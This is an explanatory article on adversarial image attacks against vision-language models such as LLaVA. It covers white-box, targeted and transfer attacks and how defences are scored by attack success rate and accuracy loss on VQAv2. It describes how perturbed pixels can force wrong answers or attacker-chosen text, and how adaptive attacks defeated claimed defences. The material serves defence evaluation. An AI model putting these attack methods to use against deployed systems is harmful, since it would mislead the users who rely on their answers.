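# Measuring defences for vision-language models by attack success and accuracy loss on VQAv2

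## Attacks on models that answer questions about images, and the two things a defence is measured on

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes an image and text and writes text in reply. Given a photograph of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?", it writes "red". An attacker can make small changes to the pixels that cause the model to answer wrongly, or to write a sentence the attacker chose, while the photograph looks the same to a person. A defence is any change to the model, its input or its output meant to make these attacks fail. Researchers judge a defence by how often attacks still succeed and how much accuracy the defended model loses on ordinary images. They often measure accuracy on VQAv2, a public collection of about 1.1 million image-question pairs with human answers, which Goyal, Khot and colleagues released with *Making the V in VQA Matter*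 (2016).

### From pixels to an answer

A typical model has three parts that run in sequence, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes in mathematical notation. An image encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A projector converts each vector into the form the language model uses. The language model then writes the answer from the converted vectors and the words of the question.

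Many encoders begin by cutting the image into small squares, for instance of 16 × 16 pixels, as Vo explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). The encoder flattens each square into a list of numbers and turns the list into a vector. Further layers then mix information between the vectors, so that each one carries something about the whole scene as well as its own patch. On the language side the model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product. With the question $q$ added to their notation, the probability of answer $y$ for image $x$ is

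$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{l} p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, q),$$

where $y_l$ is the $l$-th token and $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before it.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model on which researchers have tested several defences, follows this plan closely. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a small two-layer network to connect the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to a language model called Vicuna. They also ended each short-answer question with the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." When asked for the colour of a man's shirt, the model wrote that the man was wearing a yellow shirt without the instruction, and "Yellow" with it. The instruction matters because VQAv2 compares the model's output with short human answers, which a correct full sentence would not match.

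### What the attacker changes

A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any of these numbers may change, as a fraction of the full range. With ε = 4/255, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The limit applies to each number separately, so an attacker may change all 338,688 numbers in a 336 × 336 image, the size LLaVA-1.5 takes. In symbols, the altered image $x'$ must satisfy $\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original image and the left-hand side is the largest single change. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and say that a user might notice 4/255 when paying close attention.

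In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and uses them to calculate how the probability of an answer changes with each pixel value (the gradient). This shows which way to change each pixel to cause harm. The attacker changes the pixels slightly, brings any that have gone too far back inside the budget, and repeats. Schlarmann and Hein ran 500 rounds of such an attack against OpenFlamingo, another open vision-language model, on OK-VQA, a different set of questions about images. Accuracy fell from 34.72% to 1.92% at ε = 1/255, a quarter of the budget just described.

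Their attack was untargeted: any wrong answer would do. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses a particular output $\hat{y}$ and tries to get exactly that. With $\delta$ for the change to the image, the two problems are

$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p(y \mid x+\delta, q), \qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta, q).$$

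The untargeted attacker makes the right answer $y$ improbable, and the targeted attacker makes $\hat{y}$ probable. Getting a particular sentence takes far more rounds. In a test on 100 photographs at ε = 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein found that ten rounds of the untargeted attack badly damaged OpenFlamingo's captions, while ten rounds of the targeted attack never produced the wanted text. The targeted attack succeeded on 12% of the images after 100 rounds and on 83% after 5,000. Success also depends on the target. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, attacked two earlier question-answering models and got the answer they wanted more than 90% of the time when it suited the question, but less than 8% of the time when it did not, such as a number in reply to "what color".

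An attacker without a model's weights can attempt a transfer attack, which means altering an image to fool some other model and then using it on the intended target. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues made such images against OpenFlamingo at ε = 4/255 and showed them to LLaVA. LLaVA's score on CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match those written by people, was 25.5, against 115.5 on clean images. Both models use CLIP's encoder, which probably helps the attack transfer. They then gave LLaVA a robust encoder, one trained further on attacked images so that its features change little under attack, and it scored 115.9 on the same transferred images. But when they attacked this defended model directly, it scored only 31.0, so a test using only the transferred images would have made the defence look complete.

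An attack result means little without its threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, controls and wants. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to design adaptive attacks that use this knowledge. They point out that resistance to white-box attacks implies resistance to attackers who know less, but not the other way round.

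### Four figures from ten questions

Let $f$ be the undefended model and $g$ the defended one. For question $i$ of $N$, $x_i$ is the clean image, $x_i'$ is the image after a stated attack on $g$, and $s_i$ is the score of an answer. In the example below, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, but VQAv2 gives partial credit based on how many of ten people gave the same answer.

- Clean accuracy: $A(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\big(g(x_i, q_i)\big)$
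- Robust accuracy: $R(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\big(g(x_i', q_i)\big)$
- Utility loss, in percentage points: $U = 100 \times \big(A(f) - A(g)\big)$
- Attack success rate: $S = \dfrac{\text{attempts that reach the attacker's goal}}{\text{all attempts counted}}$

The ten questions and all the answers here are invented. The attack is untargeted, and the attacker has made a separate set of altered images for each model. Wrong answers are in italics.

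| Question (right answer) | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What colour is the bus? (red) | red | *blue* | red | red |
| 2. Is the dog asleep? (yes) | yes | *no* | yes | *no* |
| 3. How many cups are there? (3) | 3 | *1* | *2* | *2* |
| 4. What sport is this? (tennis) | tennis | *baseball* | tennis | tennis |
| 5. Is it raining? (no) | no | *yes* | no | no |
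| 6. What is on the plate? (pizza) | pizza | *cake* | pizza | *bread* |
| 7. What does the sign say? (stop) | stop | *exit* | stop | stop |
| 8. Is the man wearing a hat? (yes) | yes | *no* | yes | yes |
| 9. What room is this? (kitchen) | *bathroom* | *garage* | *bathroom* | *office* |
| 10. How many birds are there? (7) | *5* | *2* | *5* | *4* |

The undefended model answers correctly on eight of ten clean images and the defended model on seven, so their clean accuracies are 80% and 70%, and the utility loss is 10 points. Under attack, the defended model answers correctly on five images and the undefended model on none, so their robust accuracies are 50% and 0%.

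The attack success rate depends on which questions count as attempts. If only the questions that the defended model answered correctly before the attack count, there are seven, and the attacker spoiled two of them (questions 2 and 6), so the rate is 2/7, or 29%. If all ten questions count, the same two successes give a rate of 20%. Papers differ on this, as Carlini and colleagues note, so they need to state the denominator alongside the rate. In a targeted attack, only the answer the attacker wanted counts as a success. If the attacker wanted "none" on all ten images and got it once, the rate would be 10%, however many of the other nine answers were wrong.

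An answer can also stay the same under attack and still be wrong. On question 3, the defended model answers "2" before and after the attack, and is wrong both times. Six of the ten answers stay the same under attack, but only five are right. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) treats accuracy, accuracy under perturbation and unchanged predictions as three separate quantities for this reason.

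Robust accuracy can also overstate a model's accuracy under the best possible attack, but never understate it, because it is measured with one attack and a better one might have made more answers wrong. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, includes a model whose reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under the ranking's standard set of attacks, and to 7.4% when one of those attacks had 30 random starts instead of one.

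### Two useless defences

Suppose someone replaces the model with a program that answers "yes" to every question about every image. Changing the pixels can't alter its output, so an untargeted attacker can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Goyal and colleagues measured this blind baseline's accuracy on VQAv2 at 25.98% on one of the test sets and 24.04% on the validation set. The smaller of the two LLaVA-1.5 versions that Liu and colleagues tested scored 78.5%, so replacing it with this program would lower accuracy by roughly 50 points.

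Robust accuracy would expose the "yes" program, since it too would be only about a quarter, but evaluators often report attack success from a separate test in which nobody scores the answers for correctness. Schlarmann and colleagues ran such a test (alongside others that do measure accuracy). They chose six target sentences, tried to force each one on 25 images, and counted a success when LLaVA's output contained the exact target. At ε = 4/255, the attack succeeded all 150 times against the original model and never against LLaVA with their two most strongly trained encoders. It would never succeed against the "yes" program either, so nobody could tell that program from the best defences in the paper by this figure alone.

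The other useless defence is to leave the model unchanged. Its utility loss is zero, but it does not stop attacks. Under Schlarmann and colleagues' attack at ε = 4/255, the original LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 74.5% to 0.0%.

Each of these is perfect on one figure, so both figures should always be given. The two can also be mixed. Replacing the undefended LLaVA's answers with "yes" on a random tenth of the questions lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points and raises robust accuracy from zero to about 2.5%. A real defence that lowers clean accuracy by 5 points therefore needs a robust accuracy much higher than 2.5% to have achieved anything.

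How much accuracy loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. In the invented example, the defence lowers accuracy by 10 points on clean images and raises it by 50 on attacked ones, so if every error is equally bad, it is worth using only when more than one image in six has been attacked. But errors are rarely equally bad. Miscounting a flock of birds matters less than including an attacker's link to a fraudulent website in the answer. Carlini and colleagues point out that where attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much.

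### Where paired reporting came from

The argument predates vision-language models and comes from work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, observed that a constant function is very robust but "not a very interesting classifier", and included maintaining accuracy among their requirements for a defence. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses the same example, a classifier that outputs 1 for every input, and calls it useless. *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning* (2017) describes computing accuracy on both the ordinary and the attacked test set as "done in all prior work".

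Early work also showed that these two measures can make a defence look stronger than it is. Papernot and colleagues trained a second network on the first one's output probabilities, which cut the success rate of their own attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack to suit this defence and succeeded on 96.4% of images.

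In 2019 Carlini and colleagues included reporting clean accuracy in a checklist for evaluating defences, among the items whose omission can invalidate a claim of robustness. Some papers respond to the checklist directly. For example, the appendix to a later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through it item by item and states that clean accuracy was reported.

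## How VQAv2 was built and how it scores an answer

VQAv2 is the second version of a dataset, and the changes from the first make it suitable for testing attacks on images. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built the first version from 204,721 photographs in COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They paid online workers to write three questions about each photograph, 614,163 in all, and told them to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that any person could answer by looking. Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase. About 89% of the answers are a single word.

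### Answers that needed no image

The instructions asked workers for questions that need the image, but many of the answers were easy to guess without it. Goyal and colleagues report that "tennis" was right for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". This was partly because workers wrote their questions while looking at the photograph, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scored 87%. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, counted 73 questions in the first version that ask what colour the trees are, and the majority answer to 70 of them is "green".

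This would spoil a test of attacks on images. A model that has learned to answer "tennis" from the question alone will still answer "tennis" after someone alters the photograph, and an evaluator could mistake that for resistance to the attack. A defence that only made the model rely less on the image would then score well on both measures, with little loss of clean accuracy and few successful attacks.

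### A second photograph for each question

Goyal and colleagues addressed this by finding, for each question, a similar photograph with a different answer. The answers had to be balanced for each question separately because, even if "yes" and "no" were equally common across the whole dataset, a model could often guess the likely answer from a question's first few words. For example, "no" was right for 69% of the questions beginning "Is the man standing".

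They first used VGGNet, an image classifier, to turn every photograph into a vector, then took the 24 photographs whose vectors were closest to the original's. A worker saw these 24 with the question and the original answer, and picked one where the question still made sense but the answer was different. For example, "What is the woman doing?" needs another photograph with a woman in it. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became the answer for that photograph.

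The resulting answers are spread more evenly, though still far from perfectly. "Baseball" is now slightly more common than "tennis" as an answer to "what sport", and sports such as skiing and surfing appear more often. The entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose by 56% on average across question types.

For about 135,000 questions, or 22% of the first version, workers replied that none of the 24 photographs would do. Sometimes the object in question was too small to appear in the similar photographs, and sometimes the answer rarely varies, as with the colour of a banana. These questions remain in VQAv2 without a partner and make up about one in eight of its image-question pairs. For about 9% of questions, the new annotators' most common answer was the same as the old one, either because people disagreed or because the worker had picked a poor photograph. A model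 can answer both kinds of question correctly without using the image.

When a question's two paired images have different correct answers, a model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both and gets at least one wrong. A defence that blocks attacks by discarding image content will therefore lose clean accuracy on VQAv2, as it should.

The pairs can also supply targets for targeted attacks on a defended model. Xu and colleagues' attack worked best when the target answer suited the question. The partner photograph's answer does, but it is wrong for the photograph under attack. Testers can also use the pairs to count how often a model gets both photographs right, which is much harder than getting one right. One of the models that Goyal and colleagues trained on the balanced data had an accuracy of 54.57%, but it answered both questions correctly in only 17.7% of pairs and gave identical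 answers in 49.4%. The same count would show whether a model with a robust encoder can still tell two similar photographs apart. It would not measure robustness, because the partners are different photographs, not altered copies.

### Which questions an evaluator can score

Goyal and colleagues give the size of the dataset as more than 443,000 image-question pairs for training, 214,000 for validation and 453,000 for testing. The files on the download page of VQA, the project that maintains the dataset, hold slightly fewer test questions:

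| Split | Image-question pairs | Human answers public? | Where an evaluator can score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 443,757 | yes | locally |
| Validation | 214,354 | yes | locally |
| Test | 447,793 | no | on the project's server |

The test set has four parts. According to the 2017 challenge rules (VQA, 2017), test-dev is for debugging, test-standard for reporting results in papers, test-challenge for deciding the competition, and test-reserve for checking for overfitting. Teams could upload answers to a server called EvalAI ten times a day for test-dev, but only once a day and five times in total for the main test set. The server returned the total accuracy for the split.

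That is enough for measuring clean accuracy, but it is awkward for attacks. An untargeted attacker has to know the right answer to make it improbable. An attack success rate that counts only the questions answered correctly beforehand needs a score for each question, and the server returned only a total. The validation split is therefore the natural choice for testing a defence, and it is also the default in EvalScope, a benchmarking toolkit.

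The evaluator should first check that the model did not train on the validation questions. Goyal and colleagues trained on both the training and validation splits before reporting test-standard results, which is legitimate for a test-standard score but would make a validation score meaningless. If the undefended model has memorised validation answers, part of the measured utility loss may come from the defended model forgetting those answers rather than from a loss of visual ability. Subtracting a validation accuracy from a test accuracy is also a mistake, since the questions are different.

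### From a written answer to a score

The scoring program first standardises the text. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it makes everything lower case, deletes full stops that are not decimal points, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", restores missing apostrophes ("dont" becomes "don't") and replaces most other punctuation with spaces. For example, "The kitchen." becomes "kitchen" and "Two" becomes "2".

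It then compares the result with each annotator's answer and counts only exact matches. An answer of "sofa" scores zero if all the annotators wrote "couch", and "dogs" does not match "dog". Agrawal and colleagues rejected softer similarity measures because they tend to group words that a test must distinguish, such as "left" and "right".

Let $m$ be the number of annotators, out of ten, who gave the model's answer. The basic rule scores the answer as $\min(m/3, 1)$, so three matches are enough for full marks. But the program applies this rule to nine annotators at a time, leaving out each of the ten in turn, and averages the ten results. Agrawal and colleagues did this to make machine scores comparable with human scores, since an annotator's answer can only be compared with the other nine.

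Leaving out one of the $m$ annotators who match leaves $m-1$ matches, and this happens in $m$ of the ten subsets. The other $10-m$ subsets keep all $m$ matches. The VQA accuracy of the answer is therefore

$$s(m) = \frac{m}{10}\,\min\!\left(\frac{m-1}{3},\,1\right) + \frac{10-m}{10}\,\min\!\left(\frac{m}{3},\,1\right).$$

With two matches, for example, two subsets score 1/3 and eight score 2/3, so the average is 0.6. With four matches, every subset contains at least three matches, so the score is 1.

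| Annotators who gave the answer | Basic rule on all ten | VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

*The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018) gives the same values for the official evaluation tool. They also follow from the code, in a copy released by Salesforce and credited to aagrawal (2022). The code leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, counts the matches among the other nine, divides by three and caps the result at 1. It then averages the ten results.

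Agrawal and colleagues put the basic rule in their main text and the averaging in a footnote, so an evaluator can easily program the wrong one. The basic rule never gives a lower score than the averaged rule, and with three matches its score is 0.1 higher. If an evaluator computes the defended model's accuracy with one rule and takes the undefended model's accuracy from a paper that used the other, part of the difference between the two accuracies comes from the scoring.

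The scoring code turns "none" into "0" and converts number words only up to ten, so "eleven" does not match "11". If all ten annotators typed exactly the same answer, the code removes punctuation from the model's answer but not from theirs. For example, if all ten typed "t-shirt", a model that also wrote "t-shirt" would score zero, because the code changes its answer to "t shirt". This affects defended and undefended models alike, so it should make little difference to the utility loss.

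Reformatting the data can cause a worse error. The program tells annotators apart by comparing their whole records, which include an identification number. If someone keeps only the answer in each record, removing one annotator removes everyone who gave the same answer, and a unanimous "yes" scores zero. A quick test is to score made-up questions in which one, two, three, four and ten annotators match the model's answer. The results should be 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1.

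Suppose that six of ten annotators say a bus is "red", two say "maroon", one says "dark red" and one says "orange". The answer "red" scores 1, "maroon" scores 0.6 and "orange" scores 0.3. "The bus is red" scores 0 because no annotator gave that answer, so a defence that makes a model wordier can lower its accuracy even if the model recognises images just as well. If an attack changes "red" to "maroon", accuracy on this question falls by 0.4. The scoring rule doesn't define whether that counts as a successful attack, so the evaluator has to decide.

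### What a model can score without looking

Always answering "yes" scores 24.0% on the validation split, but a blind model that Goyal and colleagues trained on the questions without the images scored 43.0%. The same kind of model scored 48.2% when they trained and tested it on the first version of the dataset, so balancing lowered the score a model can get without images by only about five points. People who answered the first version's questions without seeing the photographs scored 40.8%.

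The test-standard results show where the guessing works. The last row gives the results for MCB, the 2016 VQA challenge winner, after Goyal and colleagues retrained it on the balanced data.

| Accuracy on VQAv2 test-standard (%) | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 25.98 | 61.20 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Question only | 44.26 | 67.01 | 31.55 | 27.37 |
| MCB, with the image | 62.27 | 78.82 | 38.28 | 53.36 |

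MCB scored about 12 points higher with the image than without it on yes/no questions, and 26 points higher on the "other" questions, which ask for things like colours and objects. An attack that only removed the information the model gets from the image would therefore do most of its damage on the "other" questions. The scoring program reports accuracy for each answer type as well as the total, so an evaluator gets this breakdown without extra work.

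The question-only model dates from 2016, and a recent language model might guess better because it has learned more about what bananas and buses usually look like. Recent studies that tested models without images used other benchmarks, and their results vary widely. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models, including LLaVA-1.5, on three benchmarks, and the accuracy of all seven fell to near chance without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six open models on questions designed to prevent guessing. On the easiest type of question, accuracy fell from 40–69% with the image to 5–9% without it.

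In contrast, *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) replaced the image with a plain grey one in a three-option test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored 46.8%, compared with 58.6% with the real image and 33.3% by chance. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46% of 4,751 questions. That figure overstates how well the models do without the image, because five models tried each question and many of the questions are yes/no or multiple choice, which makes lucky guesses more likely. The study's comparison of accuracy with and without the image is more useful. The image added 77 percentage points on questions about documents but only about one on a set of medical questions.

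So evaluators shouldn't apply one benchmark's blind score to another, or assume that 43% still holds for a model released this year. They can measure the blind score directly by running the undefended model on the same VQAv2 questions with a grey image in place of each photograph. The prompt should also stay the same, because in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, rewording it moved the grey-image score of another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 37.1% to 42.8%.

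A low blind score shows that a model needs the image, but not how much of it. When Lan and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the image vectors before they reached the language model, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, fell by only about 3%. If VQAv2 is similar, a defence could destroy a lot of detail while reducing accuracy only slightly. The blind score is also not a lower limit under attack, since an attacker can push a model towards answers worse than guesses.

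### Disagreement between annotators, and the room left at the top

Some questions have no right answer. Kafle and Kanan give the example of "Would you like to fly in that?", to which four annotators said yes and six said no. Both answers score 1, so an attack that flips the model from one to the other does not change the model's accuracy. In another example, annotators had to say why a woman doing a handstand might be called strong. Five answered "yes", which makes no sense but scores 1, and one answered "handstand", which scores 0.3. An attack that changed the model's answer from "handstand" to "yes" would raise the model's accuracy.

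People word their answers differently even when the question is sensible. Agrawal and colleagues found an average of 2.7 different answers per question in the first version of the dataset. Under the same scoring rule as machines, people scored 83.3% overall, with 95.8% on yes/no questions, 83.4% on number questions and 72.7% on the rest.

A model can beat this human score by matching the majority's choice of words, without being any better than people at recognising what is in the image. In the invented bus example, if each annotator is scored against the other nine, the six who said "red" get 1, the two who said "maroon" get 1/3 and the remaining two get 0, which averages 0.67. A model that has learned to give the most common answer would get 1. A perfect score on VQAv2 is still impossible, because no answer can earn more than 0.3 on a question that all ten annotators answered differently.

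MCB scored 62.3% on the balanced data in 2016, and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 78.5% in 2023, less than five points below the human score on the first version. The comparison with the human score is rough because the second version has other questions, but it suggests that a fairly small open model had already made most of the possible improvement by 2023. VQAv2 is now a poor way to compare two strong undefended models, because much of the remaining difference between them will come from wording and disputed answers.

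Saturation matters less when evaluating a defence, because the evaluator compares a model with a defended version of itself and looks for a drop in accuracy. A model that starts at 78.5% is about 34 points above the question-only baseline, so its accuracy has plenty of room to fall if the defence is bad. But when a defence lowers accuracy by only a point or so, annotators' disagreements can be as large as the effect, and the evaluator will learn more from reading the answers that changed than from the average.

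Researchers were still testing defences on VQAv2 in 2025 and 2026, and it has strong practical advantages. It has over 200,000 validation questions with public answers. Scoring only requires comparing strings, whereas longer answers often need a second model to judge them, and that model makes errors. Attacks also take less computation when answers are one word long, which helps because each image may take hundreds of rounds. A new defence for LLaVA can also be compared with the VQAv2 results that Schlarmann and colleagues published for LLaVA with its original encoder and with robust ones, both on clean images and under attack.

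## Why a defence can lower accuracy on ordinary images

A defence makes a model's answers depend less on small differences between images. Some of those differences help the model find the right answer, so a model that ignores them may do worse on ordinary images. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether this loss is unavoidable in image classifiers. Vision-language models have the same problem, and its cause depends on the kind of defence.

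### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input consists of $d+1$ numbers and has a label $y$ that is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The first number, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ numbers each follow a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

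Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$. Each of these weak numbers has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is therefore almost five points more accurate than one that uses only $x_1$.

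Now suppose an attacker can change every number by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. Shifting each weak number by 0.06 away from the label changes its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of $x_1$, because $x_1$ is always 1 or −1 before the attack. The classifier that uses $x_1$ therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under attack. Its utility loss on unattacked inputs, relative to the other classifier, is 4.87 points.

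Combining the two sources of information does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where $p$ is how often $x_1$ is right. With $p = 0.95$ the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

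The 19% comes from counting cases. Among 10,000 inputs, $x_1$ is wrong for about 500, and for nearly all of these the weak numbers point to the right class. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it must follow the weak numbers on at least 400 of the 500. The attacker then reverses the weak numbers on the other 9,500 inputs, which makes them look exactly like those 500. The classifier still follows the weak numbers at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 1,900 of the 9,500 right. It gets the original 500 wrong as well, because their attacked versions look like ordinary members of the opposite class. That leaves at most 1,900 correct out of 10,000, or 19%. More training data would not help, because the same trade-off applies even to a classifier with complete knowledge of the task.

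Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in images of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one ignored the weakest. When they trained ordinary classifiers on only the more strongly related pixels and then added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

They also tested adversarial training, which finds a damaging change to each training image and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on the changed image. With few training images, this sometimes raised clean accuracy, particularly on the digits. With the full training sets, it lowered clean accuracy, and allowing larger changes to the images lowered it further.

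### Wrong answers and fragile answers

A classifier can fail on an attacked image because it was wrong already or because the attack changed a right answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

$$E_{\text{robust}} = E_{\text{natural}} + E_{\text{boundary}}.$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but can get wrong after a change within the budget. These images lie close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer switches. In the invented ten-question example, the defended model has a natural error of 30% and a boundary error of 20%, so it gets 50% wrong under attack. The undefended model has a natural error of 20% and a boundary error of 80%. The defence therefore adds 10 points of natural error and removes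 60 points of boundary error, assuming that no better attack exists.

Zhang and colleagues give an example where reducing robust error lowers accuracy to chance. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is lower, at 50%, even though it is useless.

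Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term. If $f(x)$ is a score whose sign gives the predicted class, and $\ell$ is a penalty that shrinks as its argument grows, the method minimises the average of

$$\ell\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the answers to the clean and the attacked image, whether or not the clean answer is right. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to accuracy relative to stability. In the strip example, the method approaches the accurate classifier as $\lambda$ grows and the constant one as it shrinks. Varying $\lambda$ can therefore give one method many pairs of clean and robust accuracy, and a single reported pair describes only one setting.

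### Whether the loss is avoidable

In both artificial examples, an attacker can make an input look like a member of the other class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images from different classes are close enough for this. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two most similar training images from different classes differ by about 54/255 in at least one pixel value. Attacks on this dataset usually change each value by at most 8/255. In all four datasets they measured, the gap between classes was at least three times the usual limit on such changes, after they excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

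If images from different classes always differ by more than twice the attack budget ε, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. It assigns each image to the class that contains the most similar possible image. An attacked image is within ε of its original, so it is more than ε away from every image in another class, and the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example overlap, and that the proof requires an attacker who can cover the whole distance between the two class means.

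This argument has limits, some of which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They measured the distances between images in particular datasets, so closer pairs may exist elsewhere. The proof also uses a classifier that is given the location of every class, which a real model has to learn. The separation probably holds for most VQAv2 questions, since adding a second cup to a table changes some pixels by far more than 4/255. It can't hold for "Would you like to fly in that?", because people give different answers to the same photograph.

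Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to training methods that generalise poorly. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network reached 99.8% clean accuracy on its training images, so the loss came from poorer accuracy on new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised one TRADES model's accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack.

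Both figures rose, so at least some of the original loss was avoidable. But the ordinary network with dropout scored 96.7% on clean images, so a gap of 2.6 points remained. The experiment can't show whether better training would close that gap.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, suggest that an accurate and robust classifier may exist but need an unrealistic amount of data to learn. In their example, each input has many large features and one tiny feature. The tiny feature gives the label directly, so an ordinary classifier can be 100% accurate by reading it, but an attacker can erase it. The large features also determine the label, but through an arbitrary lookup table. For any number of training examples, Prach and Lampert choose a table with at least 64 times as many entries. A robust classifier has to guess the entries it has not seen, so its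 average accuracy under attack stays below 51%. The effect is milder on real image datasets, but they found that more training data reliably improved robustness.

These results mean that a defence will probably lower clean accuracy with current methods and data, but no theorem establishes how large the loss has to be. A defence might lower VQAv2 accuracy by only half a point.

### Robust encoders

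Training an encoder to be robust can lower accuracy by removing details needed to answer the question, or by shifting the features so that the language model misinterprets them. TeCoA and FARE, two methods for training CLIP's encoder, differ mainly in how much they allow the features to shift.

CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which turn matching pictures and captions into vectors that point in similar directions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with those of texts such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the text with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. TeCoA, which *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced, trains the image encoder to get this choice right on attacked images. The version that Schlarmann and colleagues used minimises

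$$\sum_i \max_{\lVert z-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log \frac{\exp\cos\big(\phi(z),\psi(t_{y_i})\big)}{\sum_k \exp\cos\big(\phi(z),\psi(t_k)\big)},$$

where $x_i$ is a training photograph, $z$ is an attacked copy, $t_k$ is the text for class $k$, and $y_i$ is the right class. The photographs and class names come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

The class names are used to keep the image and text encoders matched. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for models like CLIP, ordinary adversarial training with bare class labels leaves out the text encoder, and the space that images and texts share collapses.

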